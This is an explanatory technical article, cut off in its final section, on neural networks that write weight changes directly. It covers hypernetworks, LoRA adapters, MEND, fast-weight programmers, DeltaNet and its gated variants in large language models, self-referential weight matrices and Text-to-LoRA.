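# Neural networks that write weight changes directly

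## What does it mean for a network to write weights instead of training data?

In direct weight writing, a trained network outputs the change to a neural network's weights. Usually this is a second network, but sometimes a network outputs changes to its own weights. Most updates to language models are instead made by collecting or generating text, then running an optimisation procedure that adjusts the weights in many small steps to fit that text. Direct weight writing dates back to the early 1990s. Researchers have applied it to large language models mainly since 2025, to give a model a new skill or the contents of a document in about a second.

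### Weights, gradient descent and LoRA

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Most of them are in matrices. A layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a weight matrix W and passes the result on. A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next.

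Gradient descent is the usual way to find good weights. It needs examples and a loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the tokens that really come next. The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Backpropagation computes the gradient, working from the last layer back to the first. The optimiser then moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with new examples. Fine-tuning applies this procedure to a model that has already had its main training, using a smaller and more specific set of examples.

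Full fine-tuning lets every weight move, so the weight update, ΔW, is as big as the model. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model of 2020, that meant 350 gigabytes for each fine-tuned copy. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a far smaller format, which most weight-writing systems for language models now use for their output. Low-rank adaptation leaves W frozen and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

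W' = W + αBA

If W turns d_in numbers into d_out numbers, then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. Here r is small, and α is a single number that sets the strength of the change. A computes r numbers from the layer's input, and B multiplies each one by a fixed direction in the output. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it, so BA has rank at most r, however large it is. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for matrices in GPT-3 whose full rank is 12,288. The pair B and A is called a LoRA adapter. An operator can add it into W, so that the model runs no slower than before, or subtract it and add a different one.

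How big is an adapter? Take a model with 32 layers, and put rank-8 adapters on two matrices in each layer's attention block, the part that moves information between tokens. The query matrix maps 4,096 numbers to 4,096, and the value matrix maps 4,096 to 1,024. An adapter holds r × (d_in + d_out) numbers, a count that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) also gives, so each layer needs

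8 × (4,096 + 4,096) + 8 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 106,496 numbers,

and 32 layers need 3,407,872. The full matrices hold about 671 million, so the adapter is roughly a two-hundredth of their size. Still, 3.4 million numbers is a lot to ask of a network's output. A language model's ordinary output is one score per token in its vocabulary, perhaps a hundred thousand or two.

### Two routes from a text to an update

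Write c for whatever the update should draw on: a document, a task description, a complaint about the last attempt. On the data-mediated route, c first becomes a dataset D, and an optimiser turns D into the update:

c → D → gradient descent → ΔW

Context distillation is the cleanest example. Its aim is a model that answers without a text in its prompt as it would with the text there. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, set out the recipe. A language model generates questions x about c. The target model, the one whose weights will change, answers each question with c in its prompt, which gives responses y. Then a copy of the target model trains on the same questions without c until its probabilities match the original's. With θ for the target model's weights, the training looks for the ΔW that minimises

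the average over (x, y) in D of KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θ+ΔW(y | x) ),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. If this works, the model has internalised c. A single question is a poor basis, because the model overfits to it, so the recipe calls for a spread of questions, and every new document then needs its own questions and its own run of gradient descent. SEAL, a 2025 system whose language model generates a "self-edit" as training data for its own update, takes this route too.

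The direct route has one step:

ΔW = H(c)

H is a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights, or a weight update, for another network. It produces the update without a dataset, a loss or a backward pass. But H's own weights are learned by gradient descent, in a one-time phase called meta-training. Charakorn and colleagues use nearly the same objective as the one above, except that they replace ΔW with H(c), average over a large collection of documents instead of one, and adjust the weights of H.

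H can be trained without being shown a correct ΔW. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement: the target model performs the task with the weights H has produced, and the loss on its answers flows back through the target model into H. H therefore writes weights instead of training data only at the moment of updating. The questions and answers are still used, but at an earlier stage, to teach H to convert documents in general into weight changes. *vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast between adapting a model, as ordinary fine-tuning does, and learning how to adapt one.

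### What amortisation buys

Amortisation means doing one large computation in advance so that many later operations need less compute. If meta-training uses M units of compute, a run of gradient descent uses g, and a pass through the hypernetwork H uses h, then the compute saved equals the compute spent on meta-training after M / (g − h) updates.

Older figures from model editing, which corrects individual facts in a trained model, give a rough sense of the time involved. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) timed two editors on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. MEND, which uses a hypernetwork, made 10,000 updates in 98.25 seconds. ROME, which runs a short optimisation for each fact, took about 12.3 hours, or 4.4 seconds per edit. But MEND has to be trained first, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, who developed it, report takes under a day on a single GPU (*Fast Model Editing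 at Scale*, 2021). If training takes a full day and the hardware is comparable, MEND takes less total time than ROME after roughly 20,000 edits. For forty edits, ROME would be faster, taking about three minutes.

That calculation leaves out the quality of the weights. An optimiser can continue until the loss on D is low, but a hypernetwork gets one attempt, and there is little reason to expect good weights for a context unlike anything in its meta-training. Ishmam, Pham-Dinh and Marino (2026), in *Don't Retrain, Remix*, ran into this problem with web agents, which are language models that operate websites. H would have to learn to output millions of numbers from only the handful of examples that a family of websites supplies. The LoRA format also makes it harder for a hypernetwork to learn by imitating stored adapters. For any invertible r × r matrix M, the pair BM and M⁻¹A has the same product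 as B and A, so two adapters that do the same thing can have very different weights.

### What the network writes, how often, and which network does it

The word "hypernetwork" comes from *HyperNetworks* (2016), in which Ha, Dai and Le compared the generating network to a genotype and the generated one to a phenotype. In one of their experiments, on recognising handwritten digits, a hypernetwork with 4,240 parameters expanded a list of four numbers into 12,544 weights. The classifier scored 99.24%, against 99.28% for one with ordinary weights. The four numbers stay fixed after training, so this hypernetwork is in effect a way to compress weights. Their other design is closer to current direct weight writing. It used a small recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, to generate new weights for a larger recurrent network at every step. Both Ha and colleagues and *Hypernetworks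 for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's fast weights of 1992, where one network changes another's weights according to context.

Any such system must first choose what to write. In the recurrent design, generating whole matrices at every step took too much memory, so Ha and colleagues kept one fixed matrix and had the hypernetwork output a multiplier for each of its rows. Writing a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter takes 65,536 and a list of row multipliers takes 4,096. The shorter outputs are easier to learn and take less compute to produce, but they can express fewer changes. Transformer², a later system, also uses multipliers, but applies them to a matrix's singular values instead of its rows.

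Designs also differ in how often they write weights. Fast weights change with every token. The hypernetwork in *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) can produce a different LoRA adapter for every prompt, using only the prompt. *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) generates one per task from a plain-language description of the task, and Doc-to-LoRA generates one per document. In vSFT, an agent gets a new adapter after each failed attempt at a task, and the new one replaces the old.

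Writing weights for a task differs substantially from writing them for a document. *SHINE* (2026), which presents another hypernetwork for documents, argues that a task description only has to alter a model's style or bring out abilities it already has, while a document may hold facts that are new to the model or contradict what it learned before. This seems right, and it is a reason not to assume that results from one setting hold in the other. In an extreme case, Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, train a hypernetwork on one large, fixed body of facts to produce a single fixed adapter. The hypernetwork there is another way to train the adapter, with no amortisation across inputs.

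The network that writes the weight changes is usually separate from the one that receives them. The hypernetwork in Doc-to-LoRA has 309 million parameters of its own, although its input is the target model's internal activations on the document rather than the raw text. In a self-referential weight matrix, by contrast, the network changes its own weights. The network that writes the changes also need not be the one that decides their content. In vSFT, a supervisor model comments on the agent's failure, and the hypernetwork turns the comments into weights. The supervisor can be the agent itself, but a separate network still produces the weights.

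### Cases at the boundary

Routing among fixed experts is a close call. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, a router decides which of several stored sets of weights will process each token. No weight changes, so this is not weight writing. The web-agent system of Ishmam and colleagues, WebMix, goes a step further. It keeps a frozen bank of K LoRA adapters, each from training on one familiar website or site design. A router takes in a short description of an unfamiliar site and outputs one coefficient per adapter, and the update is the weighted sum

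ΔW = c₁ΔW₁ + c₂ΔW₂ + … + c_KΔW_K.

This meets the definition, but only narrowly: a trained network determines a new ΔW without running gradient descent at that moment, but it has little control over the result. With five adapters in the bank, the router sets five numbers, while Text-to-LoRA's hypernetwork sets every entry of B and A. The update can only combine what gradient descent already put in the bank. That restriction may be worth accepting when examples are scarce. On kinds of sites absent from training, WebMix gained about 8 percentage points on average over the best alternative tested. *MoEGen* (2026) combines a router with a hypernetwork. The router selects among short codes, which a shared hypernetwork expands into LoRA matrices, so the system can have many experts without storing a full adapter for each.

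MEND combines the two routes. Its input is one question with the desired answer. For example, if a model still names Theresa May as the UK prime minister, the input could be the question "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" with the answer "Boris Johnson". Like fine-tuning, MEND computes the loss on that pair and backpropagates. It then passes the gradient through a small trained network, which outputs a different update, and applies this update once to complete the edit. The method is data-mediated because it uses a gradient computed from a single example, and it is also direct weight writing because a trained network produces the final ΔW.

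MEND is practical for large matrices because the gradient of a weight matrix at a single token position always has rank 1. It is the product of a column δ, the error signal at the layer's output, and a row uᵀ, the layer's input. A network that took in the whole gradient of a d × d matrix would have d² inputs, and even a linear map from those inputs to a rank-1 update would need 2d³ weights, or two trillion for d = 10,000. MEND's editor takes in only u and δ, which is 2d numbers, and outputs replacements ũ and δ̃. The edited matrix is W − αδ̃ũᵀ, with the updates summed when there are several positions. The editor's training loss has one term that rewards the edited model for giving the new answer to a rephrased question and another that penalizes changes in its probabilities on unrelated text.

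On GPT-J, Mitchell and colleagues measured an edit success of 0.88, against 0.80 for fine-tuning on the same example, with about a quarter of the damage to the model's predictions on other text. Some edits also changed answers they should not have. After one that corrected the name of Mexico's president, the model named the same man as vice president. Many edits at once also interfered with each other, which makes ten thousand updates in 98 seconds less impressive. On a small question-answering model, success fell from 0.98 for a single edit to 0.67 for 125 simultaneous ones, and Dhankhar and colleagues report that methods of this type tend to become unstable at around 1,000 facts.

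Of the methods that do not update weights, prompt caching looks most like one that does. When a language model processes a prompt, it stores two vectors for each token in each layer, a key and a value, which later tokens use through attention. These can be saved so the model doesn't have to process the prompt again. Caching leaves every weight matrix unchanged, but it takes one pass, needs no gradient and changes how the model answers from then on. Charakorn and colleagues even show that their hypernetwork can learn to output a compressed cache instead of a LoRA adapter.

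The distinction matters in practice because an uncompressed cache grows with the text. In the 32-layer model above, if keys are the same size as values, each token adds 2 × 1,024 × 32 = 65,536 numbers, so the rank-8 adapter takes exactly as much space as the cache for 52 tokens. Every later token also has to attend to the cached entries, while an adapter can be merged into W by addition. In one simplified form of attention, however, storing a key and a value is the same arithmetic as adding a rank-1 matrix to a weight matrix, so there is no distinction between remembering a prompt and rewriting weights.

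## How can a network change its own weights as it reads?

A network can change its own weights as it reads if one part computes a small change to another part's weights at every token, and the second part uses the changed weights immediately. The first part has slow weights, which gradient descent sets during training and which then stay fixed. The second has fast weights, which usually start at zero for each new text. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a system like this in 1991. Its descendants now make up about three-quarters of the layers that carry information between tokens in some of the largest language models whose weights anyone can download.

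### Slow weights that program fast ones

The idea of quickly changing weights predates 1991. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) lists several precursors, including a 1981 proposal by Christoph von der Malsburg and a 1987 network by Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut, in which each effective weight combined a slow part with a fast part. But nobody had trained a network to determine the fast changes. Hinton and Plaut, for instance, applied the same learning algorithm to both parts at different speeds. Schmidhuber made the changes an output of the slow network. The error on the final task can then flow back through the fast weights into the slow ones, so gradient descent can train the slow network to make useful changes.

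A full matrix has too many entries for a network to output comfortably, and the 1991 design got around this with an outer product. From the input x, the slow network computes two vectors, a and b. Their outer product abᵀ is a matrix with aᵢbⱼ in row i and column j, so 2,000 outputs are enough to change a million weights. The full rule was

Wₜ = σ(Wₜ₋₁ + aₜbₜᵀ)

yₜ = Wₜxₜ

where t counts the steps, W is the fast matrix, y is the output and σ is a simple function that acts on each entry separately. The term that the slow network adds always has rank 1, like the single-position gradients that MEND works on. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, mention a second motive, which was to get more memory out of fewer trained parameters. An ordinary recurrent network with 1,000 units passes 1,000 numbers from one step to the next. A fast matrix connecting the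 same units passes on a million.

Later versions use three vectors with separate jobs. The slow network turns each input into a key k, a value v and a query q. The layer writes the value under the key and reads with the query:

kₜ = S_k xₜ,  vₜ = S_v xₜ,  qₜ = S_q xₜ

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

yₜ = Wₜqₜ

S_k, S_v and S_q are the slow weights. To see why this works as a memory, suppose the matrix holds one key-value pair. Reading it gives (vkᵀ)q = v(k·q), which is the value scaled by how closely the query matches the key. The result is v if k has length 1 and q equals k, and zero if q is at right angles to k. Given a text about a dog called Rex, the slow network might write a value for "Rex" under a key for "the dog's name", and a later query for the name would retrieve it, though a trained network's keys are unlikely to have such clear meanings.

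### Linear attention does the same arithmetic

Attention in a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, stores every past key and value instead of adding them up. Its output is a weighted average of the values:

yₜ = Σᵢ cₜᵢvᵢ, where cₜᵢ = exp(kᵢ·qₜ) / Σⱼ exp(kⱼ·qₜ)

and both sums run over all the tokens up to t. The exponentials and the division together are the softmax. Without them, each coefficient is just the dot product kᵢᵀqₜ, and then, as Schlag and colleagues show,

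yₜ = Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢᵀqₜ) = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)qₜ = Wₜqₜ.

Moving the brackets changes what the layer stores but not its outputs. The layer originally keeps a list of keys and compares the query with each of them. After the brackets move, it keeps one matrix, which is the same matrix that the fast weight rule builds up token by token.

The "linear transformer", which Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2020, is less crude than dropping the softmax. It replaces exp(k·q) with φ(k)·φ(q), where φ is a function with positive outputs. Dividing by the total still makes the coefficients sum to one, and the brackets can still be moved. The division only requires storing a running sum of φ(kᵢ) as well. A linear transformer is therefore a fast weight programmer with a normalising term, and Irie and Gershman note that later models work without that term. They also credit Jimmy Ba and colleagues with the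 same derivation in 2016, for a particular kind of recurrent network.

The matrix takes less memory and time than attention. With keys and values of 128 numbers each, attention has stored 256t numbers after t tokens, while the matrix still has 128 × 128 = 16,384. From the 65th token on, attention stores more than the matrix does, and it has to go through all of those numbers for every new query.

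Without the softmax, attention distinguishes less sharply between keys. If a query's dot products with two keys are 10 and 8, the softmax gives the first value 88% of the weight, while plain dot products give it 56%. Irie and Gershman conclude from the equivalence that, without the softmax or something similar, a memory that grows forever is no more powerful than one of fixed size.

A linear attention layer can combine the keys and values into one matrix before applying the query, so storing a prompt is equivalent to changing the layer's weights. This doesn't hold in a standard transformer, because the softmax prevents that regrouping.

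### How much one matrix can hold

Suppose a layer has written n pairs by plain addition, with keys of length 1, and now reads with one of those keys, kⱼ. The result is

Wkⱼ = vⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ·kⱼ), summing over i ≠ j.

The first term is the correct value, and the rest is interference from the other associations stored in the matrix. For arbitrary values, the interference disappears only if all the other keys are orthogonal to kⱼ. A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so the matrix can hold at most d associations without interference. A better writing rule could handle keys that aren't orthogonal, but it couldn't raise this limit, because Wkᵢ = vᵢ can hold for arbitrary values only if the keys are linearly independent, and a d-dimensional space has at most d linearly independent vectors.

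Schlag and colleagues tested this with random key–value pairs. The model read a sequence of pairs, each with a different key, and then had to return the value for one key. With 64-dimensional keys, linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs, while softmax attention had difficulty only with more than 500.

The function φ can make room for more keys by turning each short key into a longer one. In the simplest case, a key of two numbers becomes four, one for each quadrant of the plane, and only the entry for the key's own quadrant is above zero. Any two keys from different quadrants are then at right angles. Schlag and colleagues built larger versions that expand 64 dimensions to 128, 256 and 384, and errors started when the number of stored keys was near each of those sizes, as expected from the theory. There is still a limit, though, and raising it requires a proportionally larger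 fast matrix.

This limit applies to exact recall, which language models often don't need. A slightly noisy value is good enough if the right next word still gets the highest score. But a long document may have thousands of times more tokens than a key has dimensions, and a layer that can only add to its weights will eventually return an indistinct mix of stored values.

### The delta rule

A full memory needs some way of replacing what it holds, and addition doesn't provide one. Take an empty 2 × 2 matrix and store v = (3, 1) under the key k = (1, 0). The matrix becomes

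W = [3 0; 1 0]

with the semicolon separating the rows. Reading with (1, 0) returns (3, 1), as it should. Now store v = (0, 2) under the same key, perhaps because the text has just corrected itself. Adding the new outer product gives

W = [3 0; 3 0]

and reading returns (3, 3), which is neither the old value nor the new one. Even repeating a fact causes trouble, since storing (3, 1) twice returns (6, 2).

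The delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published in 1960, first reads what the matrix returns for the key and then writes only the difference:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

In the example, the old value is (3, 1) and the new one is (0, 2), so the difference is (−3, 1). With β = 1, the layer adds [−3 0; 1 0] and gets

W = [0 0; 2 0]

which returns (0, 2). With β = ½ it would return (1.5, 1.5), halfway between the two. Storing a fact a second time changes nothing, because the difference is zero. Schlag and colleagues have the slow network output β for every token along with k, v and q, so training decides when the model overwrites and when it leaves things alone. They named the resulting model the Delta Network, and later papers call it DeltaNet.

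The delta rule makes the latest entry right, but interference still distorts earlier entries with similar keys. Suppose the weights again store (3, 1) under (1, 0), and the rule then writes (0, 2) with β = 1 under an overlapping key, (0.6, 0.8). The new key returns exactly (0, 2), but the old key now returns (1.92, 1.84) instead of (3, 1).

The delta rule is also one step of gradient descent with learning rate β. If k is the input and v is the desired output, with loss ½‖v − Wk‖², then the gradient with respect to W is −(v − Wk)kᵀ. This blurs the line between writing weights directly and training on generated data, because DeltaNet's slow network in effect outputs a one-example training set and a learning rate, and the layer takes a single training step on that example. It still makes sense to classify DeltaNet as writing weights directly. Its "data" are two vectors inside the network instead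 of text that somebody could read, and the update needs no backpropagation, since the gradient of a single linear layer has an explicit formula.

In a test with 20 keys and 40 writes, where keys could recur with new values, models with the delta rule learned the task, while models with plain addition failed. Schlag and colleagues also trained language models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured perplexity, for which lower is better. With about 40 million parameters, a standard transformer scored 34.1, a linear transformer 38.3, and the same linear transformer with the delta rule 35.5. The delta rule thus closed two-thirds of the gap between the linear and standard transformers. With 90 million parameters, the three scores were 29.6, 33.0 and 31.5, and the rule closed a little under half of the gap. It reduced speed by about 5%.

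When the fast weights carried over through the text without a reset, the additive model failed, with a perplexity above 260. DeltaNet scored 29.4 with a memory of 130,000 numbers. Transformer-XL, a transformer that keeps a stretch of past activations, scored 65.5 with a memory of that size and needed eight times as much to reach 30.1. With 16 times as much, it scored 27.4, which was better than DeltaNet.

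The delta rule also lets a layer do things that fading alone cannot. Rearranged, the rule is

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. With keys of length 1, whatever the matrix held under k gets multiplied by 1 − β. If β lies between 0 and 1, old content can only shrink. If β may go up to 2, the factor can reach −1, and the layer can flip the sign of a stored number. Flipping a number at each 1 in a string of 0s and 1s is enough to track whether the count of 1s is odd or even. Irie and Gershman recommend the wider range for this reason, and report that models that only let their memory decay fail on this kind of task.

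### A matrix that rewrites itself

DeltaNet changes its fast weights as it reads, but its slow weights, S_k, S_v and S_q, never change after training. The same input to a layer therefore always produces the same key, whatever came earlier in the text. An earlier design called the DeltaDelta Net adds another programmer to modify the slow weights, but that programmer has the same problem because its own weights are fixed.

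Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, fold all the levels into one matrix. It produces the layer's output, and it also produces the key, the query and the learning rate for its own update:

[yₜ, kₜ, qₜ, βₜ] = Wₜ₋₁φ(xₜ)

v_old = Wₜ₋₁φ(kₜ)

v_new = Wₜ₋₁φ(qₜ)

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + σ(βₜ)(v_new − v_old)φ(kₜ)ᵀ

Here φ is a softmax and σ is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The last line is the delta rule again, but W now appears in every line, so an update can alter the rows that produce later keys, queries and learning rates.

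In DeltaNet, the query q reads the memory to produce the output, but in this design it fetches the new value. An update to all of W needs a value with one entry for every row of W, including the rows for k, q and β. W cannot output such a value directly, because the extra outputs would need extra rows, which would require a longer value, and so on. Feeding q back through W gives a vector of the right length without adding rows. In practice, Irie and colleagues use a separate learning rate for each of the four groups of rows that produce y, q, k and β, instead of a single one.

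Schmidhuber also described self-referential networks in the early 1990s. Those networks used special units to address their own weights one at a time by number, whereas the 2022 version changes its whole weight matrix at each step with a rank-1 update.

Gradient descent trains only the initial weight matrix, W₀. Training backpropagates the error through the whole sequence of changes the network makes to its own weights, so W₀ has to work both as a set of weights and as a procedure for changing them.

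Irie and colleagues first tried the design on few-shot image classification. In each episode, the model receives a sequence of labelled images from five unfamiliar classes, with one or five examples of each, and then labels a new image. Random guessing would score 20%. The table gives accuracy in per cent on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, and Mini-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs.

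| Model | Omniglot, 1 example | Mini-ImageNet, 1 example | Mini-ImageNet, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-referential matrix | 97.4 | 47.0 | 61.4 |
| DeltaNet | 97.2 | 47.0 | 62.7 |
| SNAIL | 99.1 | 45.1 | 55.2 |
| MAML | 98.7 | 48.7 | 63.1 |
| HyperTransformer | 96.2 | 53.8 | 67.1 |

SNAIL is a transformer-like model with fixed weights. MAML learns starting weights from which gradient descent can adapt quickly. HyperTransformer is a hypernetwork that generates the weights of a small image classifier from the examples. It beat the rest on the photographs by a clear margin, but its developers designed it for this kind of problem. Self-reference brought no visible benefit over DeltaNet here. Irie and colleagues call that satisfactory because it shows that one matrix can do the work of two networks, which is a fair but modest claim.

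Self-reference ought to matter more when the task changes midway, because a model may need a different way of adapting. So the second experiment switched from Omniglot to Mini-ImageNet partway through a sequence, without warning. The model labelled each image as it came and received the correct label one step later. The two designs scored about the same on the first task, at 92.3% and 92.2%. After the switch, the self-referential matrix scored 53.3% and DeltaNet 50.4%. The models could only guess at the first photograph of each class, and the self-referential model got 20.9% of those right. By the tenth photograph, it got 58.0% right, against 54.8% for DeltaNet.

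The third experiment used six video games from ProcGen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. One agent learned all six games from 200 levels each, over 300 million steps, and then played levels it had never met. The normalised test scores were:

| Model | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| No memory | 16.4 |
| LSTM (an ordinary recurrent network) | 15.7 |
| Self-referential matrix, updates switched off | 15.3 |
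| DeltaNet | 18.6 |
| Self-referential matrix | 20.0 |

These games don't require memory, and the LSTM's memory did not help, so the gain probably comes from adapting to the game at hand. But DeltaNet already achieves most of that gain. The self-referential agent scored only 1.4 points higher than DeltaNet, which is less than the standard deviation of either score (about 1.8). The gain also varied a lot between games. On Bigfish, the self-referential agent scored 9.0 and the version without updates scored 4.7. An agent without updates that trained only on Bigfish scored 15.8, so self-modification recovered less than half of what the agent lost by learning six games at once. The self-referential agent was also slower, running 1,700 steps a second, compared with 2,300 for DeltaNet and 3,500 for the models without fast weights.

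### In what sense is this self-modification?

The network can change only the contents of one fixed-size matrix. Each step uses the delta rule to make a rank-1 change to that matrix, and the four equations stay the same throughout. Other parts of the model, such as the image-processing layers in the game agent, never change. The matrix does contain the procedure for choosing keys and learning rates, so the network can change that procedure too, which DeltaNet cannot do. Irie and colleagues discuss recursive self-improvement as a long-term possibility, but this mechanism is much narrower than a network redesigning itself.

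The changes are also temporary. The matrix resets to W₀ at the end of each game, so nothing the agent learned carries over to the next. Within a game, though, the accumulated changes matter. When Irie and colleagues reset the matrix every 50 steps instead of after each game, the test score fell from 20.0 to 16.1, about the same as with the updates switched off. Any lasting improvement came from gradient descent on W₀, as in an ordinary network.

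Irie and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments can't fully distinguish learning within a sequence from mere memory. Networks with fixed weights can also do something similar. Irie and Gershman point to work from 2001 in which an LSTM with frozen weights learned new regression problems from the examples in its input, keeping everything it learned in its activations. So good performance on a new task doesn't prove that a network learned it by changing its weights.

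In one case, the weight changes are plainly a form of learning. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 that a plain additive layer can carry out gradient descent if its slow weights are chosen by hand. The layer receives a sequence of inputs z, each with its correct answer f(z). The slow weights are set so that the key is z and the value is the error that a starting model W₀ makes on it, W₀z − f(z). The fast matrix then adds up (W₀z − f(z))zᵀ over the examples, which is exactly the gradient of the squared error for a linear model. When a new input arrives, the layer outputs the prediction of a model that has had one step of training on all the examples so far. This shows what such a layer can do, but not whether training by gradient descent leads real language models to the same solution.

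A network that has learned how to change itself might change in ways its designers did not intend. Irie and colleagues say there is no guarantee that the matrix's changes will keep serving its training objective. They tried to interpret the game agent's four learning rates and found that all of them varied with the input and stayed between 0.50 and 0.65. They could not interpret the rates further, and token-level changes leave no record that a person could read.

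### Delta-rule layers in current models

DeltaNet has spread while the self-referential matrix has not, mainly because DeltaNet trains faster. GPUs are fast when they can work on many tokens at once. In DeltaNet, the keys, values and learning rates come from fixed slow weights, so a GPU can compute them for a whole sequence before any writing starts. It then splits the sequence into chunks, uses the attention form of the calculation inside each chunk, and passes a single matrix from one chunk to the next. This is easy when each write is a plain addition. Under the delta rule, each write depends on what is already in the matrix, and Songlin Yang and colleagues found an efficient version only in 2024. A self-referential matrix's keys can't be computed in advance, because each key depends on all the changes before it. Irie and Gershman accept that self-reference can make a model more expressive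 but say that it makes training inefficient.

The version now in wide use adds forgetting. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) gives the rule for Gated DeltaNet, which in the notation used here is

Wₜ = αₜWₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ.

The only addition is α, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input and shrinks the whole matrix before each write. If α stayed at 0.99, an entry that nothing overwrote would lose half its strength in 69 tokens. Forgetting helps in language modelling but may not help everywhere. Irie and Gershman found that it hurt performance in some game environments, in unpublished work.

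A single α makes the whole matrix decay at the same rate, but some information should last for a chapter and some only for a sentence. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from the Chinese company Moonshot, replaces α with a separate decay rate for each dimension of the key. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that KDA reduces to Gated DeltaNet if all the rates are equal, and that a single β still controls the write. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) addresses that restriction by separating erasing from writing. In the earlier example, a layer with separate strengths could erase (3, 1) completely and write (0, 2) at half strength to get (0, 1), which no single β can produce.

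Several large open-weight models now rely on these layers:

| Model | Weights available | Delta-rule layers | Other attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | October 2025 | 20 of 27 (KDA) | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 45 of 60 (Gated DeltaNet) | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 69 of 93 (KDA) | 24 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 69 of 93 (KDA) | 24 |

The counts for the first and third come from *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), and those for Qwen3.5 come from Qwen's model card. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi's announcement (2026). Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear, which had 48 billion parameters. K3.1 Pro keeps all 69 KDA layers, but its other 24 layers now attend to at most 2,048 earlier positions for each query instead of the whole text. Raschka also lists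 GLM-5.3-Flash as using KDA.

Wide use by two or three developers is some evidence that the layers work, but a model's benchmark scores are weak evidence about any one component. The best comparison is in *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which compares a hybrid with a full-attention model trained on an identical recipe. Zhang and colleagues report that the hybrid did better on every task they evaluated, including those with short texts. It also generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context, and cut the stored keys and values by up to 75%. The 75% reduction follows almost directly from the layout, since only 7 of 27 layers keep a growing store. Zhang and colleagues were testing their own design, so an independent replication would be useful.

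Marie (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, reports that Qwen3-Next, an earlier 80-billion-parameter model from 2025 that also relied largely on Gated DeltaNet, did worse than the much smaller Qwen3 32B. But Qwen3-Next was trained on 15 trillion tokens and the Qwen3 models on 36 trillion, so the Gated DeltaNet layers may not have caused the weaker results.

No model in the table uses delta-rule layers alone, probably because of the capacity limit. Each Gated DeltaNet layer in Qwen3.5 has 64 parallel value heads and keys of 128 dimensions. If every head keeps its own 128 × 128 matrix, the 45 layers together hold about 47 million fast weights. These take as much space as the 15 attention layers need for the keys and values of 3,072 tokens, and that space doesn't grow as the text gets longer. But each head can store only 128 associations without interference, and the model accepts 2,048 times as many tokens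 (262,144) without any special extension. Irie and Gershman report that standard transformers still beat fast weight models by a large margin at retrieving exact details. In a hybrid, the remaining attention layers can look up a name or a number from far back, while the fast weights carry the rest in a fixed amount of memory.

Some research models extend the analogy with training. In MesaNet and Titans, as Irie and Gershman describe them, the designers specify a loss for the fast weights, and the model runs an explicit optimiser on that loss as it reads, instead of applying a fixed one-step rule like the delta rule.

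In all the models in the table, the fast weights are tiny compared with the fixed ones, and a new conversation normally starts without them. An operator can keep them for a while, as in prompt caching, but less conveniently. With ordinary attention, one saved list of keys and values serves every text that shares any part of the same opening, because the program can cut the list off where the texts diverge. A fast matrix can't be cut this way because each write alters what was already there, so the program must save a copy at every point where it may need to resume. Each copy can be used only for texts that begin the same way. Kimi had to add code for this kind of caching to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, before K3's release.

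## How is an adapter generated from a description of a task?

A hypernetwork can turn a short description of a task into a LoRA adapter in one pass. The target model can keep the adapter for as long as the task lasts, which it can't do with the fast weights in a delta-rule layer. Text-to-LoRA (T2L), which Sakana AI released in 2025, is the usual baseline for later systems. T2L's adapters work well on tasks it wasn't trained on, but one adapter shared by all tasks works almost as well, so the description may contribute less than the headline results suggest.

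### An early version

Ye and Ren (2021), in *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description*, built a hypernetwork called HYPTER for BART, an early language model. HYPTER's adapters, an older kind than LoRA, are small two-layer networks that each sit after the attention block in one of BART's layers.

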